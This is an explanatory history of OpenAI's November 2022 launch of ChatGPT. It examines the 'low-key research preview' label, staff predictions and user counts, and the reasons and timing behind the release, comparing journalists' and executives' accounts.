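# The launch of ChatGPT as a "low-key research preview" and OpenAI's surprise at its success

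## What OpenAI released on 30 November 2022

ChatGPT is a chatbot, a program that answers typed messages in ordinary language. OpenAI, an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco, released it on the web on 30 November 2022 as a free "research preview", an unfinished version meant to gather feedback. The usual story is that OpenAI's leaders described the release to staff as a "low-key research preview", employees bet on how many people would try it and guessed far too low, and the chatbot became a worldwide hit that Google and others rushed to catch up with. Teo's *ChatGPT just turned one* gave a version of this story in Business Insider on the first anniversary of the launch.

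The story consists of three claims: that the success surprised OpenAI, that the launch was something of an accident, and that it started a race among companies to build and release stronger AI systems. Any one could be true without the others. All three depend on what OpenAI released and how it described the release at the time.

### The model and the web page

OpenAI built ChatGPT from an existing language model, a program that has processed a very large amount of text and writes by repeatedly predicting which word is likely to come next. The model came from the GPT-3.5 family, which finished training in early 2022 (OpenAI, 2022), and OpenAI trained it further for conversation. GPT-3.5 was an improvement on GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020 and which had 175 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts (HISTORY.com Editors, 2025, *ChatGPT, the generative AI chatbot,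 is released*). A stronger model, GPT-4, was still in testing in November 2022 and was not used in ChatGPT at launch. OpenAI released it in March 2023.

The further training used a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback, which OpenAI described in the same post. Human trainers first wrote sample conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, with suggestions from a model. OpenAI mixed these conversations with older training examples, recast as dialogue, and trained the model to imitate them. The trainers then chatted with the resulting chatbot. OpenAI picked some of its messages at random, generated several alternatives to each, and had the trainers rank them by quality. It used the rankings to train a second program, the reward model, to predict how highly a trainer would rank a reply. OpenAI then used an algorithm called Proximal Policy Optimization to adjust the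 chatbot so that its replies scored higher. The company repeated this process several times.

Some of ChatGPT's best-known habits came from people's rankings of its replies. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on making models do what users want, says in *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (Heaven, 2023) that nobody deliberately put in the line "As a language model trained by OpenAI". The people ranking the replies liked it, so the model learned to produce it. ChatGPT used the line so often that OpenAI listed its overuse among the chatbot's faults on the day of release.

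The public saw a web page with a text box, where users could type a message, read the reply and send follow-ups that built on the earlier exchange. The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024) traces this design to WebGPT, a December 2021 OpenAI project that searched the internet and wrote answers. The team liked its conversational interface and attached a similar one to GPT-3.5. They called the result "Chat with GPT-3.5" until shortly before the launch, when they shortened the name to ChatGPT. Nick Turley, later ChatGPT's head of product, remembers this as a split-second decision.

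### What developers already had

Software developers had by then been using OpenAI's models for more than two years through its API, which opened in 2020 (OpenAI, 2023). An API, or application programming interface, lets one program call on another. A developer's code sends text to OpenAI's servers, the servers return the model's output, and OpenAI charges for the use. People who did not write code would mostly have encountered GPT-3 inside another company's product. Heaven notes that OpenAI had not pitched any of the earlier versions to the general public.

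The original GPT-3 continues whatever text it receives, so it may respond to a question with an answer or with more questions of the same kind. In January 2022 OpenAI released InstructGPT, which it had tuned with human feedback to follow instructions. ChatGPT used the same underlying model as InstructGPT and most of the same training method, with conversational data added.

OpenAI's launch post compared answers from InstructGPT and ChatGPT. In one example, the user asks about the time Christopher Columbus came to the United States in 2015. InstructGPT's answer accepts the premise and describes a very excited visitor, while ChatGPT's answer points out that Columbus died in 1506 and then offers to imagine the visit anyway. OpenAI chose the example itself, but it illustrates the purpose of the dialogue training. According to the post, the model could answer follow-up questions, admit mistakes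 and challenge false premises.

The people who built ChatGPT described the advance to Heaven in fairly modest terms. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, said that its raw capabilities on standard benchmarks did not differ substantially from those of earlier models, but that it was more accessible and usable. Leike said the same basic models had been on the API for almost a year. Their colleague Liam Fedus said the conversational data had also mattered a good deal. In the spring of 2022, a paying developer had access to nearly the same underlying ability, but needed to write some software and careful prompts to use it. From 30 November, anybody with an account could use it for free and without instructions.

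### What OpenAI said that day

OpenAI held no press event. It published a blog post, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the chatbot on Twitter. The Verge reports a single tweet from Altman, but the text that the programmer and blogger Simon Willison reproduced on the third anniversary is a short thread (Willison, 2025). In it, Altman invited people to try talking with ChatGPT, which he called "an early demo of what's possible" with many limitations and "very much a research release". He also wrote that "language interfaces are going to be a big deal, i think", and predicted that people would get what they wanted by talking to a computer, by voice or text, for increasingly complex requests.

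The blog post is now titled *Introducing ChatGPT*, but it also circulates as OpenAI's *ChatGPT* (2022), with the subtitle "Optimizing language models for dialogue". OpenAI has edited the page since 2022, at least by adding a note at the top that the product has changed a great deal, so the wording may differ from the original. The post reads like a research announcement. OpenAI wrote that it was introducing ChatGPT to get users' feedback and learn about its strengths and weaknesses, and that use would be free "during the research preview". The post includes no price or date for a finished product.

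OpenAI listed many faults in ChatGPT. It sometimes wrote plausible but incorrect or nonsensical answers, which OpenAI said was hard to fix because the training had no source of truth to check replies against, and a more cautious model would decline questions it could answer correctly. Slightly rewording a question could turn a refusal into a correct answer. The replies were too long. The model usually guessed what an ambiguous question meant when it should have asked, and it sometimes carried out harmful requests. OpenAI asked users to report such problems through the page and ran a contest for the best feedback, with prizes of up to $500 in API credits.

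The post also describes the release as part of OpenAI's policy of iterative deployment, under which the company releases its systems in stages, learns from how people use each one, and applies the lessons to the next. OpenAI named GPT-3 and the programming model Codex as earlier stages and said that more capable systems would follow. The modest description of ChatGPT was public at launch, so it was not added later to make the success look more surprising. Altman's prediction was slightly at odds with that description, because he predicted a large future for this way of using a computer while playing down the program that had just come out.

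### The phrase "low-key research preview"

The launch post contains the words "research preview" and Altman's thread has "research release", but neither contains "low-key". Later accounts often make this unclear. The Verge, for example, writes that the team "labeled" ChatGPT a "low-key research preview", which a reader could easily take for the public label.

The phrase "low-key research preview" comes from OpenAI's internal talk and became public late. In March 2023 Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy at OpenAI, told Heaven that staff had viewed ChatGPT as a "research preview", without "low-key". The earliest datable public use of the full phrase appears to be Altman's, at OpenAI's first developer conference on 6 November 2023. According to the keynote transcript, he said that OpenAI had shipped ChatGPT "as a 'low-key research preview'" and that this "went pretty well". *OpenAI DevDay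 Key Announcements* (fmeyer, 2023), a set of notes on the keynote, had the phrase in writing by the next morning on a site where programmers share text and code.

About two weeks later the journalists Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel made the phrase widely known in The Atlantic. In the passage Willison (2023) quotes, they report that the phrase instantly became a meme inside OpenAI and that employees had it printed on laptop stickers. They also report that many employees who were not directly involved, some of them in safety roles, did not realise the launch had happened. On 30 November 2023 Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Fedus both used the phrase in anniversary posts, which Teo collected. Fedus wrote that outsiders probably thought the staff were joking, but that ChatGPT really had been their low-key research preview.

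No known document from November 2022 contains the full phrase "low-key research preview". The claim that leaders used it with staff before the launch rests on what people said a year later, when the phrase had become a flattering joke. The claim is probably true, though, because it comes from named executives as well as The Atlantic's reporting, and it agrees with the public wording of the time.

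### How many people used it

The first user count came from OpenAI. On 5 December 2022, five days after the launch, Altman wrote on Twitter that ChatGPT had crossed one million users that day. The Tech Outlook's *ChatGPT launched on Wednesday already crosses 1 million users!* (2022) preserves the tweet. Later accounts differ on who announced the figure. HISTORY.com Editors credit Altman, and Korzekwa (2023), in *How popular is ChatGPT?*, an analysis for the research group AI Impacts, found no source other than Altman's tweet. But Mollman (2022), in *ChatGPT gained 1 million users in under a week*, published in Fortune on 9 December, attributed it to Brockman, and Hao and Warzel refer to a tweet by OpenAI's president. Both men announced it, but they are not independent sources because they were reporting the same company's count. Mollman writes of people who "signed up", so the million most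 likely refers to accounts, including those of people who visited only once.

The best-known figure, 100 million monthly active users in January 2023, is an outside estimate. The investment bank UBS made it in early February, as Hu (2023) reported for Reuters in *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base*. The same analysts estimated 57 million users for the end of December, according to ITIF (2023), a technology policy institute in Washington. UBS drew on data from Similarweb, which estimates website traffic. Carr, writing for Similarweb in *ChatGPT Tops 25 Million Daily Visits*, describes the UBS figure as based only "in part" on the company's data.

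Similarweb's own estimate was about 13 million different visitors on an average day in January. Adding up the daily figures would not give the monthly total, because many people visited on more than one day. If the monthly total was 100 million, the average user visited on about four days that month. That is believable, but neither Hu nor Carr explains how UBS got from the daily figure to the monthly one.

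The same week, Kevin Roose reported a much lower number in his New York Times column of 3 February 2023. He wrote that ChatGPT had more than 30 million users and roughly five million visits a day, and attributed both figures to two people with knowledge of them. OpenAI declined to comment. Picciano (2023) reprinted the column in full in *ChatGPT Is Kicking Off an A.I. Arms Race!* Willison, in *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race*, thought the 30 million figure much more reliable, because Similarweb has to infer traffic from a sample collected partly through browser extensions.

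Different definitions of a "user" might explain some of the difference between 30 million and 100 million. They cannot explain the difference in daily visits, which Carr puts at about 25 million and Roose at five million. Roose's sources may have had old numbers. Similarweb saw traffic growing by 3.4 per cent a day over the previous month, so a count one month out of date would be too low by a factor of about 2.7, which would explain only part of the difference. It is safe to say that ChatGPT had tens of millions of users two months after its launch, but the figure of 100 million is less certain.

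The claim of a record is weaker still. The UBS analysts wrote that they could not recall faster growth in a consumer internet app, which news reports turned into the fastest growth in history. Korzekwa compared several services and found that the mobile game Pokémon GO reached 100 million downloads in 27 days, while ChatGPT took 61 days to reach 100 million users. Downloads are easier to accumulate than users, and the game had months of advance publicity, whereas Korzekwa found no news articles that mentioned ChatGPT before its launch.

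OpenAI's later counts are mostly of weekly users. *OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog* (Willison, 2025) reports that Altman gave 100 million weekly users for 2023 and more than 800 million for October 2025. In 2026 OpenAI reported more than 900 million. These figures come from the company's own records, which outsiders cannot inspect, but the company does not need to estimate its traffic.

These series are not directly comparable. A count of registered accounts includes everyone who ever signed up. A monthly count includes only people who used the service at least once that month, and a weekly count is smaller still because it leaves out anyone who skipped that week. ChatGPT had more than one billion monthly users by June 2026, according to HISTORY.com Editors, but The Information reported on 28 July that it was still approaching one billion weekly users. When OpenAI then announced "more than one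 billion active users", the statement quoted by CTV News did not specify a period and referred to the company's models in general. Willison's anniversary post gives the 800 million of late 2025 as a monthly figure, though OpenAI had announced it as a weekly one.

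## What OpenAI's staff expected

On 5 December 2022, Altman announced that ChatGPT had a million users, reportedly far more than most of OpenAI's staff had predicted. The best-known evidence is a betting pool among employees. Four published accounts describe bets or a poll, but they differ on what employees guessed.

### The betting pool

The earliest known account of the bets is Hao and Warzel's November 2023 article in The Atlantic. Willison quotes the passage, which cites one unnamed employee. The journalist Parmy Olson retold the story in the chapter *Hello, ChatGPT* of her book *Supremacy* (2024). In December 2024 The Verge described a poll on Slack, a workplace messaging service, and Hao returned to the bets in her book *Empire of AI* (2025).

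| Account | Form | Period | Guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Atlantic | Betting pool | First week | Highest 100,000 |
| Olson | Bets | First week | Highest 100,000 |
| The Verge | Slack poll | Not given | Mostly 10,000 to 50,000, with one suggestion of a million |
| *Empire of AI* | Bets on the night before | To the end of the weekend | A few thousand to tens of thousands |

Olson is probably not an independent source for the bets. She gives no source for them, though elsewhere in the chapter she credits a detail to "a person close to OpenAI", and her wording follows The Atlantic closely. Hao's two accounts are not independent of each other either, and their details differ. In the book, 100,000 is the number of users OpenAI had prepared its servers for, and the guesses are lower. Hao may have learned more in the meantime, or the employee who was the article's source may have mixed up the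 two figures.

The Slack poll is harder to reconcile with the rest, because if somebody did suggest a million, 100,000 was not the highest guess. The million may have been a remark in the discussion rather than an entry, or the poll and the betting pool may have been separate events. The Verge reports that colleagues called the suggestion wildly optimistic, and that on launch day the staff realised they had "all been incredibly wrong". But the person who suggested a million was about right, and Fedus says in the same article that the team understood the scale only the next day.

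No named employee appears to have confirmed placing a bet. The Verge interviewed Fedus, Turley, the researcher Christina Kim and the engineering lead Sulman Choudhry, but does not attribute the poll to any of them. The closest thing to a named bet is a prediction by Brockman. The New York Times reported in December 2023 that he had hosted drinks for the team on 29 November 2022 and had predicted "no more than one tweet thread with 5k likes" (passage reproduced on the blog New Savanna, 2023). His prediction was about attention rather than the number of users, and Brockman himself was the source for it, a year later. According to Business Insider's *OpenAI's president had no idea ChatGPT would be such a hit* (2023), he told his staff this on the day of the drinks, which goes slightly beyond the wording of the Times.

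Nobody has published the list of bets or the poll, so the number of participants, the stakes and the average guess are unknown. OpenAI had around 300 employees, according to *The inside story of ChatGPT* (Kahn, Fortune, 2023), and many of them did not know about the launch. The guesses are decent evidence that some of those who did know expected a small audience, but not of what the company as a whole expected.

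### How far off the guesses were

OpenAI released ChatGPT on a Wednesday, and Altman announced a million users the following Monday. That was within the first week, the period in The Atlantic's version, which ran through Tuesday 6 December. The number of users that week was therefore at least ten times the top guess of 100,000. If the Slack poll covered the same week, the number was at least 20 times the high end of the usual guesses (50,000) and at least 100 times the low end (10,000).

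The weekend in Hao's book ended on Sunday 4 December, the day before Altman wrote that ChatGPT had crossed a million users. Sunday's total was lower, but OpenAI did not publish it. Assuming very steep growth, with the number of new users doubling every day from Wednesday to Monday, gives a rough minimum. The six days would then have brought in users in the proportions 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, so the first five days would make up 31 of the 63 parts, or about 490,000 people. With slower growth, an even larger share of the million would have arrived by Sunday night. On this estimate, even a guess of just under 100,000 was too low by a factor of about five, and a guess of a few thousand by a factor of more than 100.

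The million probably counted accounts and not active users, but that difference is too small to rescue the guesses.

The server capacity in Hao's account may be a better guide to expectations than the bets, because computing power costs money and engineers normally plan for more than they expect to need. OpenAI ran out of capacity almost at once. Users in Japan crashed the site within hours, according to The Verge, and the New York Times described engineers pulling computing power from other projects. In a podcast published by OpenAI (2025), Turley recalls that the company also ran out of database connections and that some of its suppliers limited its requests. For the first weeks, visitors saw an error page with a short poem saying that ChatGPT was down.

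The failures in ordinary software are stronger evidence of low expectations than the shortage of computing power, since a company with few spare chips may run short even if it expects heavy demand. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, from September 2026, Brockman says that the login system became a big bottleneck. He also says that OpenAI's researchers already had more efficient code for running the model, but staff moved it into the public service only after the launch. OpenAI could have done much of this work beforehand if it had expected millions of users.

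### A flop or a modest success

The claim that nobody at OpenAI thought ChatGPT would succeed comes largely from Brockman. He told Forbes in February 2023, in an interview Willison quotes, that "none of us were that enamored by it" and that nobody had thought it really useful. A month earlier he had admitted to Kahn that he had doubted it too: "I don't know if this is going to work". A former employee in Hao's book gives a similar account.

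Turley agrees with them. In *Nick Turley*, an August 2025 interview on Lenny's Podcast, he explains the working title "Chat with GPT-3.5" by saying that "we really didn't think it was going to be a successful product". He says the plan was to release it before the holidays, look at the data afterwards, and then wind it down. In Genesis Accelerator's *The Launch OpenAI Never Planned*, OpenAI's former head of sales, Rosenthal, recalls a message from an executive the night before the launch: "Shouldn't really impact your team".

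Others remember expecting a much smaller success. Schulman told Heaven in early 2023 that he had expected ChatGPT to be intuitive and to gain a following, but had not foreseen mainstream popularity. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman About Building a Consumer Tech Company* (March 2025), Altman says that many colleagues expected a total flop. "I thought it was going to do well," he says, but adds that nobody expected it to do as well as it did.

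Altman had roughly estimated his own error much earlier, on 12 January 2023, at a San Francisco event held by StrictlyVC, a media company that covers venture capital. According to StrictlyVC's *OpenAI Sam Altman Interview (2023/01/19)* (2023), a machine-made transcript, he said he would have expected "maybe like one order of magnitude less of everything", and mentioned both hype and users. Tech Monitor reported both at the time, while the shorter quotation in Kahn's article includes only hype.

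An order of magnitude is a factor of ten. Altman was speaking six weeks after the launch, when ChatGPT probably had tens of millions of users. A tenth of that would have been a few million, which is a good result for a free demo. A tenth of the first million users would have been 100,000, the top guess in The Atlantic, but that milestone was well past when he spoke. The remark was off the cuff and shouldn't be read too precisely, but it is consistent with his later claim that he expected ChatGPT to do well.

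Both groups had reasons to remember things as they do. Brockman and Turley's low expectations make the success look like the public's own discovery and help excuse the outages. It is also easy to admit a mistake that turned out so well. Still, Brockman was saying this within two months of the launch, and the thin preparations support his account. His "none of us" is an overstatement, because Schulman and Altman remember otherwise.

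Altman's 2025 account has the opposite bias, because it credits him with more foresight than his staff. His January 2023 statement deserves more weight, because he made it sooner after the launch and in the same interview called himself "miscalibrated" for failing to foresee the public's surprise. His launch-day prediction that language interfaces would be "a big deal" shows that he believed in the general idea, but it was not a forecast for this release.

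Altman's account of what he expected contradicts a colleague's. He told Stratechery that traffic fell every night in the first days, that everyone thought the viral moment was ending, and that the next day's peak was always higher. By the fifth day, he says, he recognised the pattern from start-ups he had advised, and he called the company together to warn that things would get "very crazy". Andrew Mayne, who sat in a meeting about the "low-key research preview", remembers Altman saying at the Christmas party, several weeks after the launch, that the excitement would die down. Altman may have expected a frantic few weeks and then a decline, but he now tells the story differently. Mayne gave his account on OpenAI's own podcast, which he hosts, and had no obvious reason to make Altman look short-sighted.

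Brockman, OpenAI's president, also expected a great success, but not until GPT-4. In his anniversary post of November 2023, which Teo reported, he wrote that the team had expected the real excitement to come with that model. He told Stratechery in 2026 that his "prediction error" was not foreseeing that people would love GPT-3.5. He said he had thought of ChatGPT as a way to test the servers and software before GPT-4 arrived, and had been sure that GPT-4 would change the world.

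### What the early tests had shown

OpenAI had tested the chatbot on outsiders before the launch, with discouraging results. According to The Verge, the team gave a prototype to about 50 friends and relatives, and Turley emailed every one of them daily to ask how it was going. Fedus, who could not recall exact figures, thinks about 10 per cent used it every day. Brockman remembers OpenAI paying about 200 testers to use the chatbot. He told Stratechery that a close look showed some signs of real demand, but that from a distance there seemed to be none. He also told Kahn that the beta testers had not taken to ChatGPT as OpenAI had hoped, partly because they did not know what to talk to it about. It is unclear which group he meant, or how much the two overlapped.

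These tests were a poor way to predict the chatbot's audience. Only five of the 50 testers, or 10 per cent, used it daily. Even in a random sample, that result would be compatible with a true share anywhere between about 3 and 22 per cent, and this sample was not random, because the testers were friends who received a daily email from the product's manager. A low average can also hide a few very keen users. Kim recalls two friends, both company founders, who talked to the chatbot for 12 to 16 hours a day. The team later took the same 10 per cent as a sign that ChatGPT might last, which suggests that the figure was hard to interpret at the time.

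OpenAI's staff were not much more impressed. Mark Chen, now chief research officer, says on the OpenAI podcast that Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist, asked the model ten hard questions the night before the launch. Chen recalls that Sutskever found perhaps five of the answers acceptable. Staff were still asking that night whether people would respond to the chatbot at all.

### Why insiders misjudged it

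OpenAI's leaders most often explain their low expectations by saying that they were comparing ChatGPT with GPT-4. The stronger model had finished training in about August 2022, so staff had been using it for about three months by the time ChatGPT launched. Brockman recalls that it gave sensible answers to almost any question and earned the top mark on an Advanced Placement biology exam for American high-school students. He told Stratechery that whenever a new model arrives, the staff see only the flaws in the old one. Altman told the same publication that, after they had grown used to GPT-4, "we no longer thought 3.5 was very good". The public could not make that comparison. Olson points out that most people knew chatbots as voice assistants like Alexa or as customer-service programs.

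Altman did not offer this explanation in January 2023, when he said he needed to think more about why he had been wrong. OpenAI had not yet announced GPT-4, so he may not have been free to mention it. But Agarwal made a more general version of the point to Heaven that spring, saying that people who work on the models all the time forget how surprising they can be to outsiders. Several people have given much the same account, and it is plausible.

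A second reason was that developers had had access to nearly the same model for most of a year. Altman told StrictlyVC that he had assumed somebody else would build a chatbot with it, and that OpenAI had urged its customers to do so. If none of them had produced a hit in that time, OpenAI's staff could reasonably doubt that a chat interface would make the model popular.

This inference is weak because the API had tested the technology on developers and the products they chose to build. According to Altman, GPT-3 had supported a real business in only one field, copywriting. He also told Stratechery that developers were already chatting with the models in the Playground, OpenAI's test page, simply because they found it interesting. This chatting was a better sign of what the public would do than the lack of successful products, and Altman says it was one reason OpenAI built a chatbot.

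Recent precedents were also bad. OpenAI had shown a chatbot at Microsoft's developer conference earlier in 2022 and attracted almost no interest, according to The Verge. Shortly before ChatGPT's launch, Meta had withdrawn its Galactica bot, which had produced false research. Kim says the team expected either indifference or contempt.

The outside testers were also lukewarm, and most of them had presumably never used GPT-4, so the comparison with GPT-4 cannot be the whole explanation. One likely difference between the private test and the public release is that public users could see what other people were doing with ChatGPT. Olson describes them competing on Twitter to get the funniest or strangest text out of it, and posting screenshots of poems, raps and emails. One user asked for instructions, in the style of the King James Bible, for removing a peanut butter sandwich from a video recorder.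 By the first weekend, anyone on Twitter had hundreds of examples to copy, instead of having to think of a use for the chatbot alone, as a tester did.

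## Why OpenAI released it when it did

OpenAI's staff expected little from ChatGPT, yet the team cancelled its Thanksgiving plans to finish it. OpenAI had already trained GPT-4 and planned to launch a chatbot built on it in early 2023. In November 2022, its leaders decided to release one within weeks, using the older GPT-3.5. They have since given several reasons for the change, and journalists who spoke to unnamed employees report another, that OpenAI was afraid a rival would launch first.

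### The rumour about Anthropic

The earliest detailed account is Roose's New York Times column of February 2023, which Picciano reprinted. Roose writes that in mid-November an executive told staff to release a free chatbot in two weeks. People with knowledge of the company told him the plan until then had been to launch GPT-4 in early 2023, along with a few chatbots for trying it out. But some executives worried that rivals would upstage OpenAI by releasing chatbots before GPT-4 was ready. They also thought feedback on an old model would help improve the new one.

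Roose did not name a rival, but Hao names Anthropic, which Dario Amodei and several colleagues founded after leaving OpenAI in late 2020. In her account, a rumour that Anthropic would soon release a chatbot led OpenAI's executives to ship their own within two weeks, although Anthropic was not planning to release one soon. Olson also writes of rumours about Anthropic in *Hello, ChatGPT*, as does Reuters in a June 2026 article that Daily Sabah published as *Anthropic vs. OpenAI*. According to Reuters' sources, the rumours prompted Altman in mid-November to tell staff to get a chatbot ready as quickly as possible. One source remembered the mood as "we got to ship this in two weeks".

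The rumour was correct that Anthropic had a chatbot, but wrong about its release. Amodei said in February 2026 that Anthropic had an early version of Claude before ChatGPT came out and chose not to release it (Tech Newsday, *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT*, 2026). Anthropic's real plans do not count against this account, because OpenAI could still have acted on a mistaken belief about them.

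Its weakness is that all the known sources are anonymous, and Hao, Olson and Reuters may have spoken to some of the same people. Altman and Brockman don't mention rivals when they explain the launch to Stratechery, but this is only weak evidence against the account, because executives have an obvious reason to prefer a story about planning to one about fear. Roose's column also appeared only nine weeks after the launch, before OpenAI's leaders had told their own versions many times.

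### The executives' explanations

In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* (March 2025), Altman said he had begun to think that releasing GPT-4 and a chat interface together would strike people as "basically a pass of the Turing test", a test of whether a machine can pass for a human in conversation. He wanted to spread out the shock by releasing the chat interface with GPT-3.5 first and the stronger model later. Most of his colleagues were against this because they did not think the chatbot would be very good, but he says he finally told them "Let's do it". OpenAI still expected to launch GPT-4 in January, so the chatbot had to come out before the holidays.

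This explains why OpenAI used a model that its staff no longer admired. The January date also gives a reason to hurry other than competition, and the argument fits the staged releases described in the launch post. But it does not explain why the plan changed in November. Brockman had been sure since about August that GPT-4 was important. An executive who wanted to introduce the public to chatbots gradually could have proposed this in September and given the team two months.

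Brockman told Stratechery that he wanted the servers and software "battle-tested" before GPT-4. This was sensible, since a small private trial would hardly have revealed problems such as the overloaded login system. But a test in October or December would have worked just as well, so this aim does little to explain the date. Brockman also described it as his own thinking about the launch, and he may not have been speaking for the others.

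Forbes reported in February 2023 that OpenAI almost didn't release the chatbot. In the passage Willison quotes, Altman and his colleagues shelved it in autumn 2022 to concentrate on tools for particular fields. They changed course in November, after those tools had failed to catch on inside the company and products such as Stable Diffusion, a rival image generator, had set off an AI boom. Other reports support parts of this. The Verge describes a debate over whether to narrow the chatbot to meetings, writing or coding, in which Schulman argued for keeping it general. Reuters reports that some employees were working on a "super-assistant" while Schulman worked separately on a chat interface.

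If Forbes is right, OpenAI could move fast because it already had a nearly finished chatbot. Roose likewise writes that executives decided to "dust off" an unreleased one. This fits less well with Altman's account, in which a chatbot was always the plan, but the two accounts may concern different projects. OpenAI could have abandoned the general chatbot based on GPT-3.5 while still intending to build one on GPT-4. The reference to Stable Diffusion also suggests that OpenAI felt pressure from the whole market, not only from Anthropic.

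Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, told CNBC that some weeks before the launch the executive team spent an entire meeting on whether to release the tool, which was unusual because Altman likes to move quickly between topics. In the interview, which OODA Loop summarises in *OpenAI COO Brad Lightcap talks about ChatGPT launch*, Lightcap said people were unsure whether it was the right thing to do or worth their time. OpenAI had few spare chips and thought of itself mainly as a company that made tools for developers and businesses. Altman favoured "just trying it" because he thought there was something important and personal about communicating with the models in text.

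Most of these motives are compatible. A rumour about a competitor would have given OpenAI a reason to hurry, and Altman's argument would have made the weaker model acceptable. The company would also have gained feedback and a test of its servers even if few people used ChatGPT. According to The Atlantic's article on ChatGPT's third anniversary, excerpted in Briefly's *The World Still Hasn't Made Sense of ChatGPT*, Altman hoped both to beat a competitor to market and to see how ordinary people would use the company's AI.

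The accounts disagree about whether OpenAI would have released a chatbot that November without the rumour. Altman's version implies that it would have, because of the January deadline. Hao's and Reuters' versions imply that it would probably have waited for GPT-4. The rumour seems to explain the date better, since a plan to release the technology in two steps did not need to begin with a two-week rush.

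Written messages between the executives from the first half of November, or notes of the meeting Lightcap described, could settle the question, but none appear to be public. If Altman was arguing for an early release of GPT-3.5 before he heard about Anthropic, his account would be largely right, and the rumour would at most have brought the date forward. If a November launch was first mentioned in a discussion of Anthropic, the other reasons would look more like justifications that executives found after they had decided.

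### The timetable

Olson gives the earliest date for the announcement to staff, writing that managers said in early November that they would launch a chatbot in just a few weeks, and that about a dozen people worked on it. Roose puts the order in mid-November and the launch thirteen days later, which dates the order to about 17 November. Reuters also gives mid-November. In The Verge's account, Schulman made the final decision with two weeks of the month left, on about 16 November.

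These dates are close enough to refer to one decision. Olson may be using "early November" loosely, or managers may have told the small team some days before the rest of the staff. The other accounts agree with each other, which is fairly strong evidence for 16 or 17 November, even if some of the reporters shared sources.

Altman's date is harder to believe. He told Stratechery that OpenAI decided "shortly after Thanksgiving", which fell on 24 November in 2022. That would have left less than a week, and it conflicts with the two-week sprint reported in The Verge and with Lightcap's meeting some weeks before the launch. Altman was unsure of the date and worked it out from a memory of returning from a holiday, or something like one, to find the team ready to launch that day or the next. He is probably remembering the final go-ahead.

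He also remembers saying "Absolutely not" to the working title, "Chat with GPT-3.5", only a day or so before the release. Almost nobody outside the field knew what GPT-3.5 was, so keeping that name until the last day or two suggests that the team had thought little about a mass audience.

The accounts also differ on who made the decision. Altman says he had the final say, and Reuters reported that he ordered the release. But Fedus and Kim told The Verge that Schulman had the deciding vote, and that he and Altman pushed for an early release because they thought it was important to get AI into people's hands quickly. The simplest way to reconcile these accounts is that Altman approved the release and Schulman, who was working on the chat interface, chose the day.

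### The objections inside OpenAI

Some employees thought the chatbot was not good enough to release. Kim and Fedus recall that people wanted to wait for something more polished, especially after seeing other companies' chatbots fail. Roose mentions Meta's BlenderBot, released months earlier to little success, and writes that some staff expected a chatbot built on an old model to seem boring. The obvious alternative was to wait a few months and use GPT-4.

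Olson reports that other employees worried about safety and were uncomfortable releasing the tool so quickly, because they did not know how the public might misuse such a fluent and capable model. It also made frequent factual errors. Management gave assurances that this was only a "low-key research preview" partly to answer such worries. The Atlantic's anniversary article reports that leaders also told staff not to frame the release as a product launch. The objections that journalists have recorded may understate the concern, because the safety staff who did not know about the launch could not have objected to it.

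According to Olson, Altman had two replies. The first was that hundreds of OpenAI's staff had already tested and vetted the chatbot. The company had between 300 and 375 employees that winter, so "hundreds" would mean more than half. That is possible if many people tried the chatbot without knowing when it would come out. Developers had also been using much the same model, so its abilities and weaknesses were already partly known.

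Kim told The Verge that much of the system was complete two weeks before the launch, but nobody had tested its security vulnerabilities. The team spent much of the remaining time on red teaming, which differs from ordinary trial use because testers deliberately try to make the system misbehave. OpenAI therefore did most of this testing after it had chosen the launch date, which makes it less likely that bad results would have stopped the release. For GPT-4, OpenAI allowed about six months between the end of training and the launch.

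Altman's second reply was that people needed to get used to artificial intelligence before GPT-4 arrived. This is the argument behind iterative deployment, the policy OpenAI cited in its launch post. If OpenAI was going to release GPT-4 within months anyway, releasing GPT-3.5 first let it make its mistakes with the less capable model.

The policy supports releasing something before GPT-4, but it does not require releasing it to everyone at once or on two weeks' notice. OpenAI had released its image generator, DALL-E 2, more gradually earlier the same year. It first admitted people from a waiting list of about a million, as a precaution against offensive or harmful pictures, and opened the system to everyone after five months. ChatGPT was open to anyone with an account on the first day. A waiting list would also have given OpenAI feedback, with less load on its servers.

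Learning from a release also depends on having enough people to study what users do. Olson writes that after the launch OpenAI's safety staff struggled to monitor the rapidly growing traffic for abusive queries. The company did learn from its users, and within weeks it was making changes in response to complaints, such as those about the length of ChatGPT's replies. But those who had worried that OpenAI was not ready to detect misuse on a large scale seem to have been right.

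### Whether the launch was an accident

OpenAI released ChatGPT deliberately. Executives spent a whole meeting debating whether to release it, Altman overrode a majority that he says was against him, and a team worked through a national holiday to meet the date. Altman told Stratechery that OpenAI had talked about building a chatbot even before it opened its API in 2020, but had not thought the models good enough.

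Although OpenAI released ChatGPT deliberately, the result can fairly be called an accident. Altman says he joined OpenAI to run a research laboratory and did not expect to run "a big consumer Internet company". By his account, OpenAI went from basically not being a company to being a large one in six months, and had to build its corporate side along the way. Turley says he would not have wanted to ship ChatGPT just before a holiday week if he had known how big it would be. Altman also says the weaker model kept demand low enough for the company to survive those months, though he does not claim to have planned this.

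The release itself is better described as hurried than accidental. The deadline was two weeks, red teaming came late and the name was chosen at the last minute, although the hurry affected the final preparations more than the technology. Calling the whole episode an accident makes it easy to forget that some employees had asked for more time and their leaders had refused.

### What the board knew

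OpenAI's board of directors may have had no say in the launch. Helen Toner, who was a director at the time and voted to dismiss Altman a year later, said on a podcast in May 2024 that the board "was not informed in advance" and "learned about ChatGPT on Twitter". OpenAI did not immediately comment, according to Bloomberg's report, which the South China Morning Post published as *Former OpenAI director details ousting of CEO Sam Altman*. Bret Taylor, who joined the board after Altman's dismissal and was its chair by the time of the podcast, told the podcast he was disappointed that Toner "continues to revisit these issues". In the quoted reply, he did not dispute what she said about ChatGPT.

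Her statement cannot be literally true of the whole board, because Altman, Brockman and Sutskever were directors and knew about the launch. She must have meant the directors who did not work at OpenAI. That is plausible, since many employees had not heard about the launch either.

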